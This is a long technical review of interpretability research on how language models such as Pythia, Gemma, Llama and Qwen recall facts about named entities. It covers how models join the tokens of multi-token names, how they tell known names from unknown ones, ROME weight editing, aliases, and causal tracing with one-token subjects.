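Each term is 1 if the token is present and 0 if not, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the output is 1 only for the full name. (Pythia's neurons use a smoother version of this function.) One neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so the hypothesis lets each neuron respond to several athletes and each athlete activate several neurons. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also fire for Tim Jordan, but combining many neurons should cancel such errors, as when three neurons together identified "social security" in Gurnee and colleagues' study. Once active, the neurons would write everything the model has stored about the athlete.

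If the neurons work directly from the tokens, the MLP layers don't need each other's outputs. To test this, the team replaced what one MLP layer passes to a later one with its average, for every pair of layers. Performance dropped significantly, especially for connections from MLP 2. But this could also happen if MLP 2 always changed the tokens in the same way and the later layers had adapted to that change.

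The hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts that the model could recall about Michael Jordan, switched off each neuron in turn, and compared the effects across facts. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of one of his Olympic Games, perhaps because both answers are years. The test covered only one famous athlete, and the network may compensate when it loses a single neuron.

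A third test measured how much of the AND the neurons compute themselves. For any quantity in the model, such as a neuron's activation, the team defined the non-linear excess:

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(neither)

Each E is an average over names of that type. The excess is 0 if the first name and surname contribute separately, 1 for a perfect AND, and −1 for an OR. The team then compared each neuron's excess before and after its activation function, because a neuron that only amplifies an AND from an earlier layer already has the excess in its input. For the median athlete, only about 23% of the excess that reached the probe came from neurons that computed the AND themselves and fed head 20 directly.

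The team warns against relying too heavily on this measurement, because it takes differences of differences and involved many subjective choices. But all three tests give consistent results, and they rule out the idea that a single layer of name detectors writes out all the facts at once.

### Hashing the name before the lookup

Under the hash-and-lookup hypothesis, the first MLP layers scramble, or hash, the sum of a name's tokens into a vector nearly perpendicular to that of every other name, including names that share a token. Later layers then match this vector to facts. This would solve the Michael Duncan problem, because a neuron could respond to the vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to those for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. It would also explain why different facts about Jordan use different neurons.

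Under the strong form of the hypothesis, hashing ignores what a name refers to, so a probe for sport should do no better on the hashed vectors than on a random input, then improve suddenly in the lookup layers. Instead, accuracy rose fairly smoothly from MLP 2 onwards, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5. Hashing should also treat all names alike, but the MLPs wrote larger vectors for known names than for unknown ones, which the team made by combining every one-token first name in its athlete data with every one-token surname. This difference already appeared in MLP 1, before the reduced model's lookup begins.

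The evidence in favour comes from a test of the equation at the start of this section. Take two real athletes A and B, and swap their surnames to get C and D. Let M be the output of an MLP layer and C′ and D′ be arbitrary unknown names. Then

linearity broken = ‖M(A) + M(B) − M(C) − M(D)‖ / ‖M(A) + M(B) − M(C′) − M(D′)‖

This score is 0 if the layer treats the tokens separately, and about 1 if the swapped names are no closer to the real ones than unrelated names are. Most of the MLP layers scored 0.6 to 0.7. Layers with shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4, so training has made these layers process the tokens less separately than an arbitrary MLP would. In the residual stream, which also keeps the original tokens, the score rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6.

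The team also found a single neuron in layer 5 that fires more for baseball players than for other athletes, with an AUROC of 0.89. Setting its activation to the average raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal that is already there, but its AUROC was still 0.83 after the team removed that signal and two related directions from its input weights. On ordinary text it also responds to "External" in the heading "External Links". Part of the lookup may therefore be in recognisable neurons, but most of it seems to be spread across many neurons.

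Nanda and colleagues therefore reject pure hashing but think a partial version may be true, in which early layers both scramble names and add some information about sport. That version is hard to test because it is compatible with almost any mixture of the two.

### Whether a lookup has parts to understand

The fourth post, also from Google DeepMind, argues that the failure was predictable. An image classifier can detect edges and shapes that many pictures share, and researchers can hope to find those steps inside it. Facts like an athlete's sport mostly lack such shared features. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help predict Donovan Mitchell's team, so the network has no general intermediate steps to compute.

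A researcher can still describe every neuron exactly, as a table of its outputs for each name. The output of a neuron that gives 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge can be written as 3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge, with one more term for each remaining name. The network's output is a sum of such tables, but this description is no shorter or clearer than the list of facts. The team also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels, and these were no easier to interpret.

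The argument depends on how close the task is to pure memorisation. The post likens an intermediate case to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be learned separately. Facts about athletes fall in between, since the name tokens alone give 50% accuracy and names may hint at a person's background. The argument also shows only that there is no reason to expect training to produce meaningful intermediate steps, not that none exist.

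Nanda and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat the early layers as a black box that turns names into multi-token embeddings, and to focus on what these embeddings represent and how later layers use them. This seems reasonable when the early layers depend mainly on the name, as they did here, but researchers who don't understand the lookup will find it hard to check whether they have found every fact it adds. The evidence also covers only 1,500 facts of one kind, compared with about 50,000 neurons, and Nanda and colleagues expect recall that takes several steps of reasoning to work differently.

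Neel Nanda, who led the project, reviewed it about a year later in a comment on the first post. He called the results "fairly negative" and concluded that researchers should pursue other approaches, such as transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer with a sparser network that is easier to read. He still considered the circuit analysis one of the studies of factual recall he trusted most, while admitting his bias. He had seen little work build on it, and he thought six to seven months of full-time work was much too long for the project.

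*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a different account, in which the subject's embedding holds the facts instead of the MLP. In its experiments, the embedding comes to contain all of the subject's attributes at once, and a separate linear map for each relation can recover the matching attribute. The MLP only learns to select the attribute that the relation calls for. This could describe how later layers use a name's vector, but a name of several tokens has no embedding of its own, so the early layers would still have to produce an equivalent vector.

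### Names the model doesn't know

The lookup must also handle names that have no stored facts. MLP outputs were larger for known athletes, an early sign that the network distinguishes known names from unknown ones. The team also found that MLP 1 seems to affect whether the later heads attend to the name at all, although it is unimportant for determining the sport.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this distinction with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an internal vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

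x ≈ b + Σ a_j(x) d_j

Each direction d_j is a latent, a_j is how active it is, and for any given x most of the a_j are zero. The researchers collected basketball players, films, cities and songs and asked Gemma 2, Google's open model from 2024, about their attributes. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each latent, they computed

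separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

and the reverse for known names. They measured this at the last token of the name and picked the latent whose worst score across the four categories was highest. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the scores levelled off around layer 9. The chosen unknown-name latent fired on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and the known-name latent fired on the correct versions. So a small change to a familiar name can be enough to make the network treat it as unfamiliar.

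Gemma 2 seems to join names much as Pythia does, with early heads gathering the name at its last token and later heads extracting attributes from there. The later heads paid more attention to known names. Adding the unknown-name direction at the last token of a known name reduced this attention, and the known-name direction increased it. In the chat version, adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline almost all of 100 test questions. With the known-name direction, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

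The amounts they added were about twice the size of the state itself, and later work suggests that this matters. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the separation between known and unknown names and a strong steering effect, which raised the share of declined answers from 33% to 79%. When they set the unknown-name latent, at the last token of the name only, to a high value that it reaches on ordinary inputs, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Setting it to the value reached in the original steering raised the share by 12 points.

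They also copied values between matched questions. If Y is the share of answers declined, the fraction that a latent carries is

fraction = [ Y(known name, latent value from unknown name) − Y(known name) ] / [ Y(unknown name) − Y(known name) ]

The unknown-name latent accounted for 0.12 of the difference and the known-name latent for 0.05, neither clearly different from zero. A cruder direction, the average difference between states for known and unknown names, accounted for 0.27 in Gemma and 0.89 in Llama 3.1 8B. But giving an unknown name the known name's value along this direction removed only 0.07 of the difference in Llama, compared with 0.61 in Gemma. Whether a name is familiar does seem to influence the answer, but that information isn't confined to one latent, and the two models use it differently.

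Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, reached a similar conclusion from invented names such as "Norlandia". A probe perfectly separated questions about invented names from questions about real places and things from layer 5 of Gemma 2. Yet amplifying by up to 50 times a latent that fires on unrecognised names produced no extra refusals. This latent was different from Ferrando and colleagues', and the probe read the end of the question, so it could have used the wording as well as the name. Galeone and colleagues reply that one attention head also separated obscure real names from common ones.

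The most direct evidence on how a name carries facts comes from Che and Li, who asked the chat version of Gemma 2 the same questions with a common name and with a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for the same video game. Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole state from the last token of the common name to the last token of the alias, at the known-name latent's layer, recovered 10.6 points of this gain. Copying only the latent's value recovered none of it. So the state at the end of a well-known name contains enough information for the model to answer questions it can't answer from the alias alone, but copying the whole state doesn't show which part of it holds the facts.

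## Is everything about a name held at its last token?

Interpretability researchers often treat the vector at the last subject token as if it represented the whole entity. They read facts from it, copy it between prompts and use it to decide where to change a model. The experiments so far support a weaker claim. For example, Che and Li's copying experiment doesn't show that the vector holds everything about the video game, or that later layers ignore the other tokens of its name.

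The difference matters most for methods that edit a model's weights. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues developed alongside causal tracing in 2022, identifies the subject of an edit only by a vector at its last token.

### How ROME uses the last token

ROME changes a single MLP, in layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. The MLP's output at a given position is Wk, where k is the vector of its neurons' activations at that position and W is a matrix. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which k is the key and Wk is the stored content. For example, they might want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris.

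1. They run the model on a set of short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average k at the last subject token. The average is the key k*.
2. They search for an output v* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP wrote it at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. They change W so that k* produces v*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible:

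W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

Here C is a matrix that records how keys vary in ordinary text, estimated from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia. Multiplying W′ by any other key k gives

W′k = Wk + r(k) (v* − Wk*), where r(k) = (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

The ratio r(k) is 1 when k equals k*, and near 0 for keys that have little in common with k*. So the edit takes effect at any token whose key is similar enough to k*. It works as an edit about the Space Needle only if the last token of the tower's name has a distinctive key, and roughly the same key whichever name the text uses.

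In 7,500 test cases, the edited model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did the same for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For related subjects that share the original answer, such as the Louvre when the edit concerns the Eiffel Tower, the correct answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Taking the key from an earlier or later token gave worse results.

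These tests don't cover aliases, because the rephrased prompts keep the same name. They also don't necessarily include other names that end in the same token, because the related subjects only have to share an answer with the edited one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* showed that edits can succeed far from the places that tracing identifies, so a successful edit isn't good evidence that the original fact was stored at the edited location.

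### Writing out a name from one vector

One way to find out what the vector contains is to have the model write the name from it. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) did this in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They saved the state at the last token of a name and fed it to the model as if it were a token embedding. After it, in place of a worded prompt, they put a vector trained to make the model write the name, which they call a task vector. They trained one task vector per layer and left the model's own weights unchanged.

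The names came from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of texts with labelled names. The Pythia tokenizer splits 87% of the names into two or more tokens. The best models (Pythia 6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3) wrote up to about 65% of the names exactly. The table gives the results for Phi-2, an open Microsoft model with 32 layers. In some runs, the prompt also contained the text the name came from.

| Vector given to Phi-2 | Original text in the prompt | Exact matches |
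|---|---|---|
| Last token of the name, best middle layer | No | 64% |
| Last token of the name, embedding only | No | 33% |
| Average of the embeddings of all the name's tokens | No | 51% |
| Last token of a random three-token sequence, best layer | No | 9% |
| Last token of the name, layer 20 | Yes | 93% |
| Last token of a random three-token sequence, best layer | Yes | 19% |

An embedding contains no information about earlier tokens, yet the model could still write a third of the names from it (second row). Some of these names were a single token, and for the others the last token must have been enough to guess the rest. So the layers account for only about half of the 64% in the first row.

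Morand and colleagues take the low scores for random sequences as strong evidence that models represent names in a specific way. The comparison isn't quite like for like, since some of the names have only one or two tokens and the random sequences all have three. A random sequence is also likely to be much rarer than a name, and frequency turned out to matter a great deal.

Whether the model could write a name depended mainly on how often the name occurs in the Pile and less on its length, though the two are hard to separate completely because long names also tend to be rare. The state in the middle layers was usually enough to recover all the tokens of a frequent name, much as if the name had its own vocabulary entry, but it usually wasn't enough for a rare name.

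One vector can hold a long, rare name, so a lack of space doesn't explain this. Morand and colleagues also started from random noise and optimised a vector until the model wrote a chosen name from it, and this worked for almost any name of reasonable length. But models don't normally store long, rare names in one vector. The 93% in the table fits the evidence from He and colleagues that a model copies a name from the name's own tokens. When the name is in the prompt, the vector only has to indicate which name to copy.

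Phi-2 wrote "Yangon" for "Rangoon", which counted as a failure although they are the same city, so exact matching underestimates what the vector holds. Its other failures included "Carlo Mazzone" for "Roberto Mancini", both figures from Italian football, and "Peter Huber" for "Guenther Huber". In the Huber case, the vector kept the surname but did not identify the person. If ROME's key has the same weakness for an obscure name, an edit about one Huber could affect another. Whether it would depends on r(k), which nobody seems to have measured for such pairs.

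### Spelling and facts pull in different directions

Morand and colleagues then looked for a better vector than the last token's. Averaging the states of all the name's tokens helped Phi-2 write the name, with and without the text. So did passing the state through a trained linear map, which they call cleaning. It makes sense that averaging helps, because the earlier tokens' states still contain the spelling that token erasure removes from the last one. But averaging loses the tokens' order, and with embeddings alone Phi-2 wrote "YALIT" for "ITALY".

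The ranking reversed when they tested facts. They fitted a linear map from the vector for a landmark, such as the Eiffel Tower, to the vector for its country, using only 50 examples:

z(country) ≈ A z(landmark) + b

They used the task vector to write out the predicted country. With the plain state from the last token, the output exactly matched the right country for up to 74% of landmarks outside the training set. Averaged and cleaned vectors did worse. Other relations, such as which constellation a star belongs to, gave similar results.

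This supports ROME's choice of token. For relations, the last token's state was the best single vector they tried, and pooling the states of all the name's tokens would probably make a worse key. However, they kept only facts that the model already knew, which will favour well-known names. The result also shows that the vector that best reproduces a name may not be the best one for reading or editing what the model knows about its bearer.

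A task vector can also decode names from the states of tokens outside names. Morand and colleagues call this the Entity Lens because it extends the logit lens from single vocabulary entries to whole names. In the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it decoded "Paris" from "City of Lights" and "Eiffel Tower" from `landmark`, although neither name appears in the text. The model had therefore represented the Eiffel Tower at a token that isn't part of any name for it.

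The tool is biased toward producing names because its training rewards them. In a sentence about the mathematicians Gaston Julia and Benoit Mandelbrot, it produced "Gaston Julia" even at the word "and" in one layer. It also gives one answer per state without ranking alternatives, so a confident reading and a guess look alike. Morand and colleagues describe the tool as a preliminary demonstration.

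### One entity under several names

A vector that stands for an entity should be similar across mentions of that entity, and different when the same words refer to something else. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how well this holds in GPT-2, two Llama-2 models, Llama-3-8b and Mistral-7B, using the state at the last token of each labelled mention in about 160,000 English sentences.

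Sakata and colleagues presented each sentence twice and used the state from the name's second occurrence, so that it could also reflect the words after the name. That is reasonable for testing what a model can distinguish, but it probably overstates how much the last token holds after a single reading.

They grouped the states into clusters around each entity's average and scored the result in two ways. Purity is the share of a cluster's members that really refer to its entity. Inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that fall in its cluster. The two combine into

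F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

which is 1 for perfect clusters. They then plotted F1 against two kinds of difficulty. Ambiguity is high when the same words often refer to different things, as "Oxford" refers to a city and a university. Variability is the average difference in spelling between an entity's names, from 0 for identical names to 1 for completely different ones.

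Sakata and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it. The five models scored 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 for variable names, well above static word vectors. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from data grouped by name and the second from data grouped by entity.

In Llama-2-7b, the score for ambiguity rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. Georgia the country and Georgia the US state, mixed together at first, were clearly separate by then. The score for variability rose from 0.3 to 0.81 over the same layers. Both scores then fell, possibly because later layers shift towards predicting the next word. The best layers were about a fifth of the way through the network, roughly where Kaplan and colleagues could first read out whole words in the same model.

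The information that separates entities also fits in a few dimensions. After reducing Llama-2-7b's states from 4,096 dimensions to 20, Sakata and colleagues got an F1 of 0.90, 3% lower than before. They reduced the states because distance-based scores are misleading in high dimensions, where even random vectors score nearly perfectly.

The reduction method, linear discriminant analysis, uses the entity labels to pick the directions that best separate the groups. A high score shows that such directions exist, but not that the model uses them. The random baseline didn't include this step, but the static word vectors did and still scored much lower.

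The ambiguity results suggest a problem with step 1 of ROME. Averaging the key over random texts removes the context that distinguishes the two Georgias. An edit about the state's capital might then also affect the country, or apply weakly to both.

Aliases are a larger worry. Clusters got noticeably worse once variability exceeded 0.8, and Llama-2-7b's F1 was only 0.5 in such cases. One example is the basketball club Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. If its two names produce such different vectors, r(k) is probably small for the second name, in which case an edit made under the first won't carry over to the second.

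Sakata and colleagues found a matching difference in behaviour when Llama-2-7b completed prompts such as "[X] was founded in" with different names for the same organisation. On average, 71% of answers agreed with the most common one for 20 organisations with similar names, compared with 39% for 20 organisations with very different names. They attribute the inconsistency to confused entity representations, but a simpler explanation is that the model may be less familiar with unusual aliases, as in Che and Li's experiment. In a more direct test, they inserted a name's vector into a question asking which of two entities it referred to, and Llama-2-13b chose correctly about 74% of the time. This accuracy correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well an entity's vectors separated from those of other entities.

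### When an earlier token is enough

Causal tracing doesn't always find that a name's last token is decisive, and Meng and colleagues give several exceptions in an appendix. When GPT-2 XL recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the important state is at "Windows". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it is at "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, it seems to be at "Madame". In other traces, no token of the name stands out. Meng and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so we don't know how common such cases are, and averaging over 1,000 prompts would hide them.

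In all three examples, the earlier word alone is enough to infer the answer. Windows is a Microsoft product, and "Madame" suggests France whoever the woman is. The model can use these clues without having worked out the full name.

A model might recognize a name before its last token. Feucht and colleagues suggested in a footnote that a model may already have settled on the Eiffel Tower at `iff`, but they didn't measure it. The idea is plausible because a language model predicts the next token at every position. If `el` and `Tower` almost always follow, representing the tower at `iff` would help the model predict them, and the early layers could begin adding facts about Paris there.

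A head in Pythia 2.8B attends to an earlier token of some athletes' names, which may be a sign that not everything about a name is held at its last token. A proper test would involve reading facts from each token of a name in turn, and comparing names that are predictable from their first tokens with names that aren't.

If models often recognize a name before its last token, a probe that reads only the last token will sometimes detect this too late and miss the position where it happened. An edit at the last token will also leave the original fact in place at the earlier one, where later attention heads can still read it. The model may then give the new answer on the test prompt but the old one on a prompt that draws more on the earlier position. Editing the earlier token instead isn't an easy solution. "Eiffel Tower" begins with the same tokens as "Eiffel 65", an Italian pop group, so an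 edit there that changes the tower's location could also affect what the model says about the group.

### Heads that read a different span

ROME also requires the researcher to say which words are the subject. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) found cases where attention heads draw on words that don't match the labelled subject. They were looking for internal vectors from which a linear probe can identify the relation between two entities, such as a bridge crossing a river. They used four instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a text with the two entities blanked out and had it write the complete text. The probe read the model's state just before the second entity.

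Popovič and Färber trained some probes on each attention head's full output at that position, and others on only the part that came from the last token of the first entity. In a test with five possible relations, where guessing gives 20% accuracy, the probes on full outputs reached 90 to 91%, while those on the last-token part reached about 65%.

The gap doesn't show that facts about the subject are elsewhere. The rest of the sentence describes the relation, so a probe that can't use those tokens should do worse. If anything, 65% is high, and it suggests that heads already extract something specific to the relation from the subject's last token. They might only be extracting the type of entity, since a relation such as "mother" fits a person better than a bridge.

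The more relevant evidence comes from splitting a probe's decision into contributions from each token. One text describes Jörmungandr, a sea serpent in Norse mythology also known as the World Serpent. The dataset labels "World Serpent" as the subject, but the contributions came mainly from "Jörmungandr", and apparently not from its last token. In another text, about the ice hockey player Bob Bourne, they came from the longer phrase "Bourne's father Bob Bourne". In both cases, the phrase the probe relied on correctly describes the labeled entity. Popovič and Färber suspect that such mismatches with the labels help explain the last-token probes' poor results.

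These are only two examples, and the probe got the second one wrong. The scores also explain only the probe's decision, and the model may use other information to choose its next word. But the mismatch would affect ROME in an ordinary case, when a text introduces an entity under two names. An edit keyed to the last token of one name can leave the attention heads able to read the old fact from the other.

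## Does recall happen elsewhere when the subject is a single token?

Some names, such as "France", are a single token in most vocabularies, so the network has the whole name before the first layer. If the early layers matter at the last subject token mainly because they assemble the name there, one-token subjects should show a different pattern from multi-token ones.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) seems to be the only paper that repeats causal tracing with one-token subjects. It does so to check an unexpected result from Alibaba's Qwen models.

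### Early attention in Qwen

Choe and colleagues compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The four DeepSeek models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its larger model R1. For each model, they took 100 CounterFact statements that the model completed correctly, added noise to the subject and restored one component at a time.

In most GPT and Llama models, the early MLPs at the last subject token had the largest effects, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model distilled onto it, early attention had a large effect, concentrated in the fourth layer. Choe and colleagues concluded that these models store many facts in early attention layers.

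Their next experiment didn't fit this conclusion. In a test similar to Meng and colleagues' freezing test, they restored a clean state, then held the output of either attention or the MLP at its corrupted value in the layers where that component's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention held at corrupted value | MLP held at corrupted value |
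|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLPs about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues attribute this to the method, because information that can't pass through one attention layer may pass through another. They therefore set each module's output at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They counted how many of the model's top 50 vocabulary entries were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject, a looser version of Geva and colleagues' attributes rate. Removing early attention substantially lowered this count in Qwen and its DeepSeek relative.

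Both results could be right. If early attention in Qwen brings the earlier tokens of a name to the last one, removing that attention would prevent the model from identifying the person in the prompt. The model would then fail to recall the facts even if the MLPs normally supply them. The freezing test starts from a clean state that may already contain the joined name, so attention would matter little in that test and the MLPs would matter a lot.

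The division between families is also less sharp than the paper's summary suggests. Early attention contributed strongly in GPT-2 Large, and removing it caused a clear drop in Llama-3.2-3B. The appendix describes the Qwen family as using both attention and MLPs in the early layers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, independently traced Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B and found that the MLP was the main early site in both, with a secondary attention effect in Qwen. They restored ten neighbouring layers at once, whereas Choe and colleagues describe restoring one. Restoring a single layer would favour an effect concentrated in one attention layer. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) also found a strong attention effect at the last subject token in EuroLLM, so the effect isn't unique to Qwen.

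### One hundred one-token subjects

Choe and colleagues suspected that multi-token subjects might be causing the attention effect. They rewrote CounterFact prompts to make 100 with one-token subjects, worded so that all the models gave the same answers, then repeated the tracing on the four models in the table.

The attention effect remained with single-token subjects. GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B still showed the largest effects in early MLPs, while the effects in Qwen and its DeepSeek relative were still more concentrated in early attention than those in the GPT models. Choe and colleagues conclude that this is an intrinsic property of Qwen. The result counts against joining as the whole explanation, since a one-token subject has nothing to join. However, they present the results as plots and compare Qwen with other models rather than with its own earlier result, so the attention effect could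 have shrunk without disappearing.

The result also doesn't show that attention stores the facts. The experiment adds noise only to the subject's one embedding, so every token before it is the same in the clean and corrupted runs. Attention can't use later tokens, so its output at the subject can differ between the runs only because the subject's own vector differs. Restoring that output therefore restores information computed from the subject token. An attention head whose weights hold facts would have this effect, but so would a head that only copies the token's identity back into the residual stream for the MLPs to use.

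The researchers also compared the models' MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size, but none of these design features separated the two groups. For example, Llama-3.2-1B has the same attention type as Qwen and a similar vocabulary size, but its recall pattern is like GPT-2 XL's.

The experiment also produced a result they weren't looking for. In all four models, the causal effect increased at the token immediately after the subject, such as `is` in "France is located in". They don't report how much it increased, or whether the effect at the subject fell.

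### Do facts accumulate across a name?

Choe and colleagues suggest that when a name has several tokens, the model may accumulate factual knowledge across them and combine it at the last one. A single-token name has too few positions for this, so the model may also rely on the token after it.

It is unclear what would accumulate across the tokens of a name, because the early ones usually can't have facts about its bearer yet. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for editing at the last subject token. Exceptions such as "Windows Media Player" depend on the particular name. Geva and colleagues saw facts build up over the layers at the last subject token, and a one-token subject has just as many layers and needs none of them to join tokens together.

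Diffusion language models offer a partial test, because they fill in masked tokens and let every position attend to the entire text. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports that in LLaDA-8B, one such model, edits at the first subject token, the last subject token, or the average over the subject each succeeded in at least 97.5% of cases. So when several positions have access to the whole name, edits can work at more than one of them.

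This suggests another explanation for the larger effect at `is`. After a one-token subject, the next token can read the whole name from the subject's position in the first layer. After a longer name, it has to collect the pieces itself or read them after they have been joined at the last subject token. That joining took from one layer to ten for two-token words in Busigin and Pinter's experiments. The next token would therefore start gathering facts earlier after a one-token subject, even if there were no shortage at the subject to make up for. If so, the increase should be larger in GPT-2 XL, which joins names slowly, than in Llama. But access to the name can't be all that matters, because Park and Jo found that edits in LLaDA and another diffusion model became much less effective immediately after the subject.

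A restoration experiment shows that a clean state at the next token helps when the subject is corrupted, but it can't show that the model normally uses that state, because in an ordinary run the final position can read the subject directly. When He and colleagues blocked that direct route, the words after a name rarely held enough information for the model to copy it. A similar test here would block the final position's attention to `is`. If that hurts recall more for one-token subjects than for longer ones, the next token does carry more for one-token subjects.

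### Short names are more frequent

Even if the increase is real, the number of tokens may not cause it. Tokenizers keep frequent words whole, so one-token names tend to appear more often in the training data.

First names are more likely to be a single token if they are common and short. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, tested 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register with 12 tokenizers, and only 23,095 were a single token for at least one of them. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a name's frequency multiplied the odds of this by 2.94, and an increase of one standard deviation in its length in characters roughly halved them. These are frequencies among Florida voters, not in training text. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) counted how often 608 first names appear in Wikipedia and a collection of books, and found that one-token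 names were generally more frequent there too. *Different Tokenization Schemes Lead to Comparable Performance in Spanish Number Agreement* (2024) found the same pattern for 2,071 Spanish plural nouns.

A model probably knows more about frequent names and is more confident in its answers about them. To test how confidence affects causal tracing, Park and Jo sorted facts into thirds by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. In Llama-3-8B, restoring the early site recovered 72.6% of the lost probability for the least confident third and 85.9% for the most confident. In Qwen2.5-7B, it recovered 72.0% and 77.0%. The peak stayed at the last subject token in every third.

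So if frequency acts through confidence, it should make the effects larger without moving them to another token. That is some evidence against frequency as the cause of a shift. But Choe and colleagues report effects as raw differences in probability. When the model is more confident, there is more probability to recover, so the effect at `is` could grow along with all the others. Dividing by the total effect, as Park and Jo do, would remove most of this problem.

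### Noise on one embedding or on several

The corruption differs too. A three-token name gets three separate draws of noise and a one-token name gets one, each with the same spread. It isn't obvious which does more damage. The model may be able to guess a three-token name from whichever embedding survived best, but a one-token name has only one embedding. On the other hand, a frequent name may be easier to recognise through noise. Choe and colleagues don't compare the total effect in their two sets of prompts, though this comparison would show whether the noise was equally destructive.

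The choice of corruption can change the result of causal tracing a lot. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) traced facts in GPT-2 XL using 145 pairs of prompts. They corrupted the subject either by adding noise or by replacing it with another subject of the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". With noise, the effect of the MLPs at the last subject token had a clear peak around layer 16. With replaced subjects, the peak was two to five times lower and no longer stood out.

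Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text never produces. They don't claim the noise results are wrong, and replacement gave the sharper peaks in some arithmetic tasks. But if noise can change a peak's height that much within one set of prompts, we can't assume it affects one-token and multi-token subjects equally.

### Wording, position and sample size

To get 100 usable prompts, Choe and colleagues changed the wording as well as the subjects, and the wording includes the token after the subject. A rewritten prompt might put a more informative word there, such as "borders" instead of "is", and a clean state at that word would then help more whatever the subject's length. Requiring the same answers from all the models probably also favours easy facts, since the models include GPT-2 XL and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

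The subject's position in the prompt also matters. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2024) investigates why a single ROME edit sometimes ruins a model. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits involved a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and its internal state was very different from those of later tokens. Putting random text before the subject removed the difference.

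If some of the one-token subjects came first in their prompts, GPT-2 XL's state at the subject would be unusual for reasons unrelated to factual recall, and the next token would be the first normal one. This explanation works less well for the Llama models, whose tokenizers normally add a start marker before the prompt. When Yang and colleagues removed that marker, ROME edits ruined the Llama models too.

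The sample of 100 prompts is also small for comparing positions. When Park and Jo divided their facts into narrow ranges of confidence, the peak for Llama-3-8B was 45% in a group of 32 facts and 71% in both neighbouring groups, which had 36 and 62. They attribute the dip to the small number of facts. A sample of 100 is more reliable than one of 32, but without error bars we can't tell whether a moderate increase would appear again in a new sample.

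### A controlled comparison

No later study seems to have repeated the tracing with subjects of different lengths. The closest is *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), which varied the length of the answer. One-token answers appeared among the top predictions by layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama-3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer took until layer 25 in both. But one-token answers are probably also more frequent, so frequency may explain the difference here too.

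Nayeem and Rafiei used a better design, although they weren't studying factual recall. They paired 200 one-token first names with names of two or three tokens, matched on frequency, number of characters and demographic group. They measured how strongly the model's middle layers favoured adjectives such as "excellent" after each name. The one-token names scored higher on average in all four settings, with large gaps in Qwen3-4B, very small ones in Llama-3.1-8B and mixed results in Ministral-3-3B. So a difference between one-token and longer names can remain after matching. Nayeem and Rafiei caution that they couldn't observe how often each name occurred in the training data.

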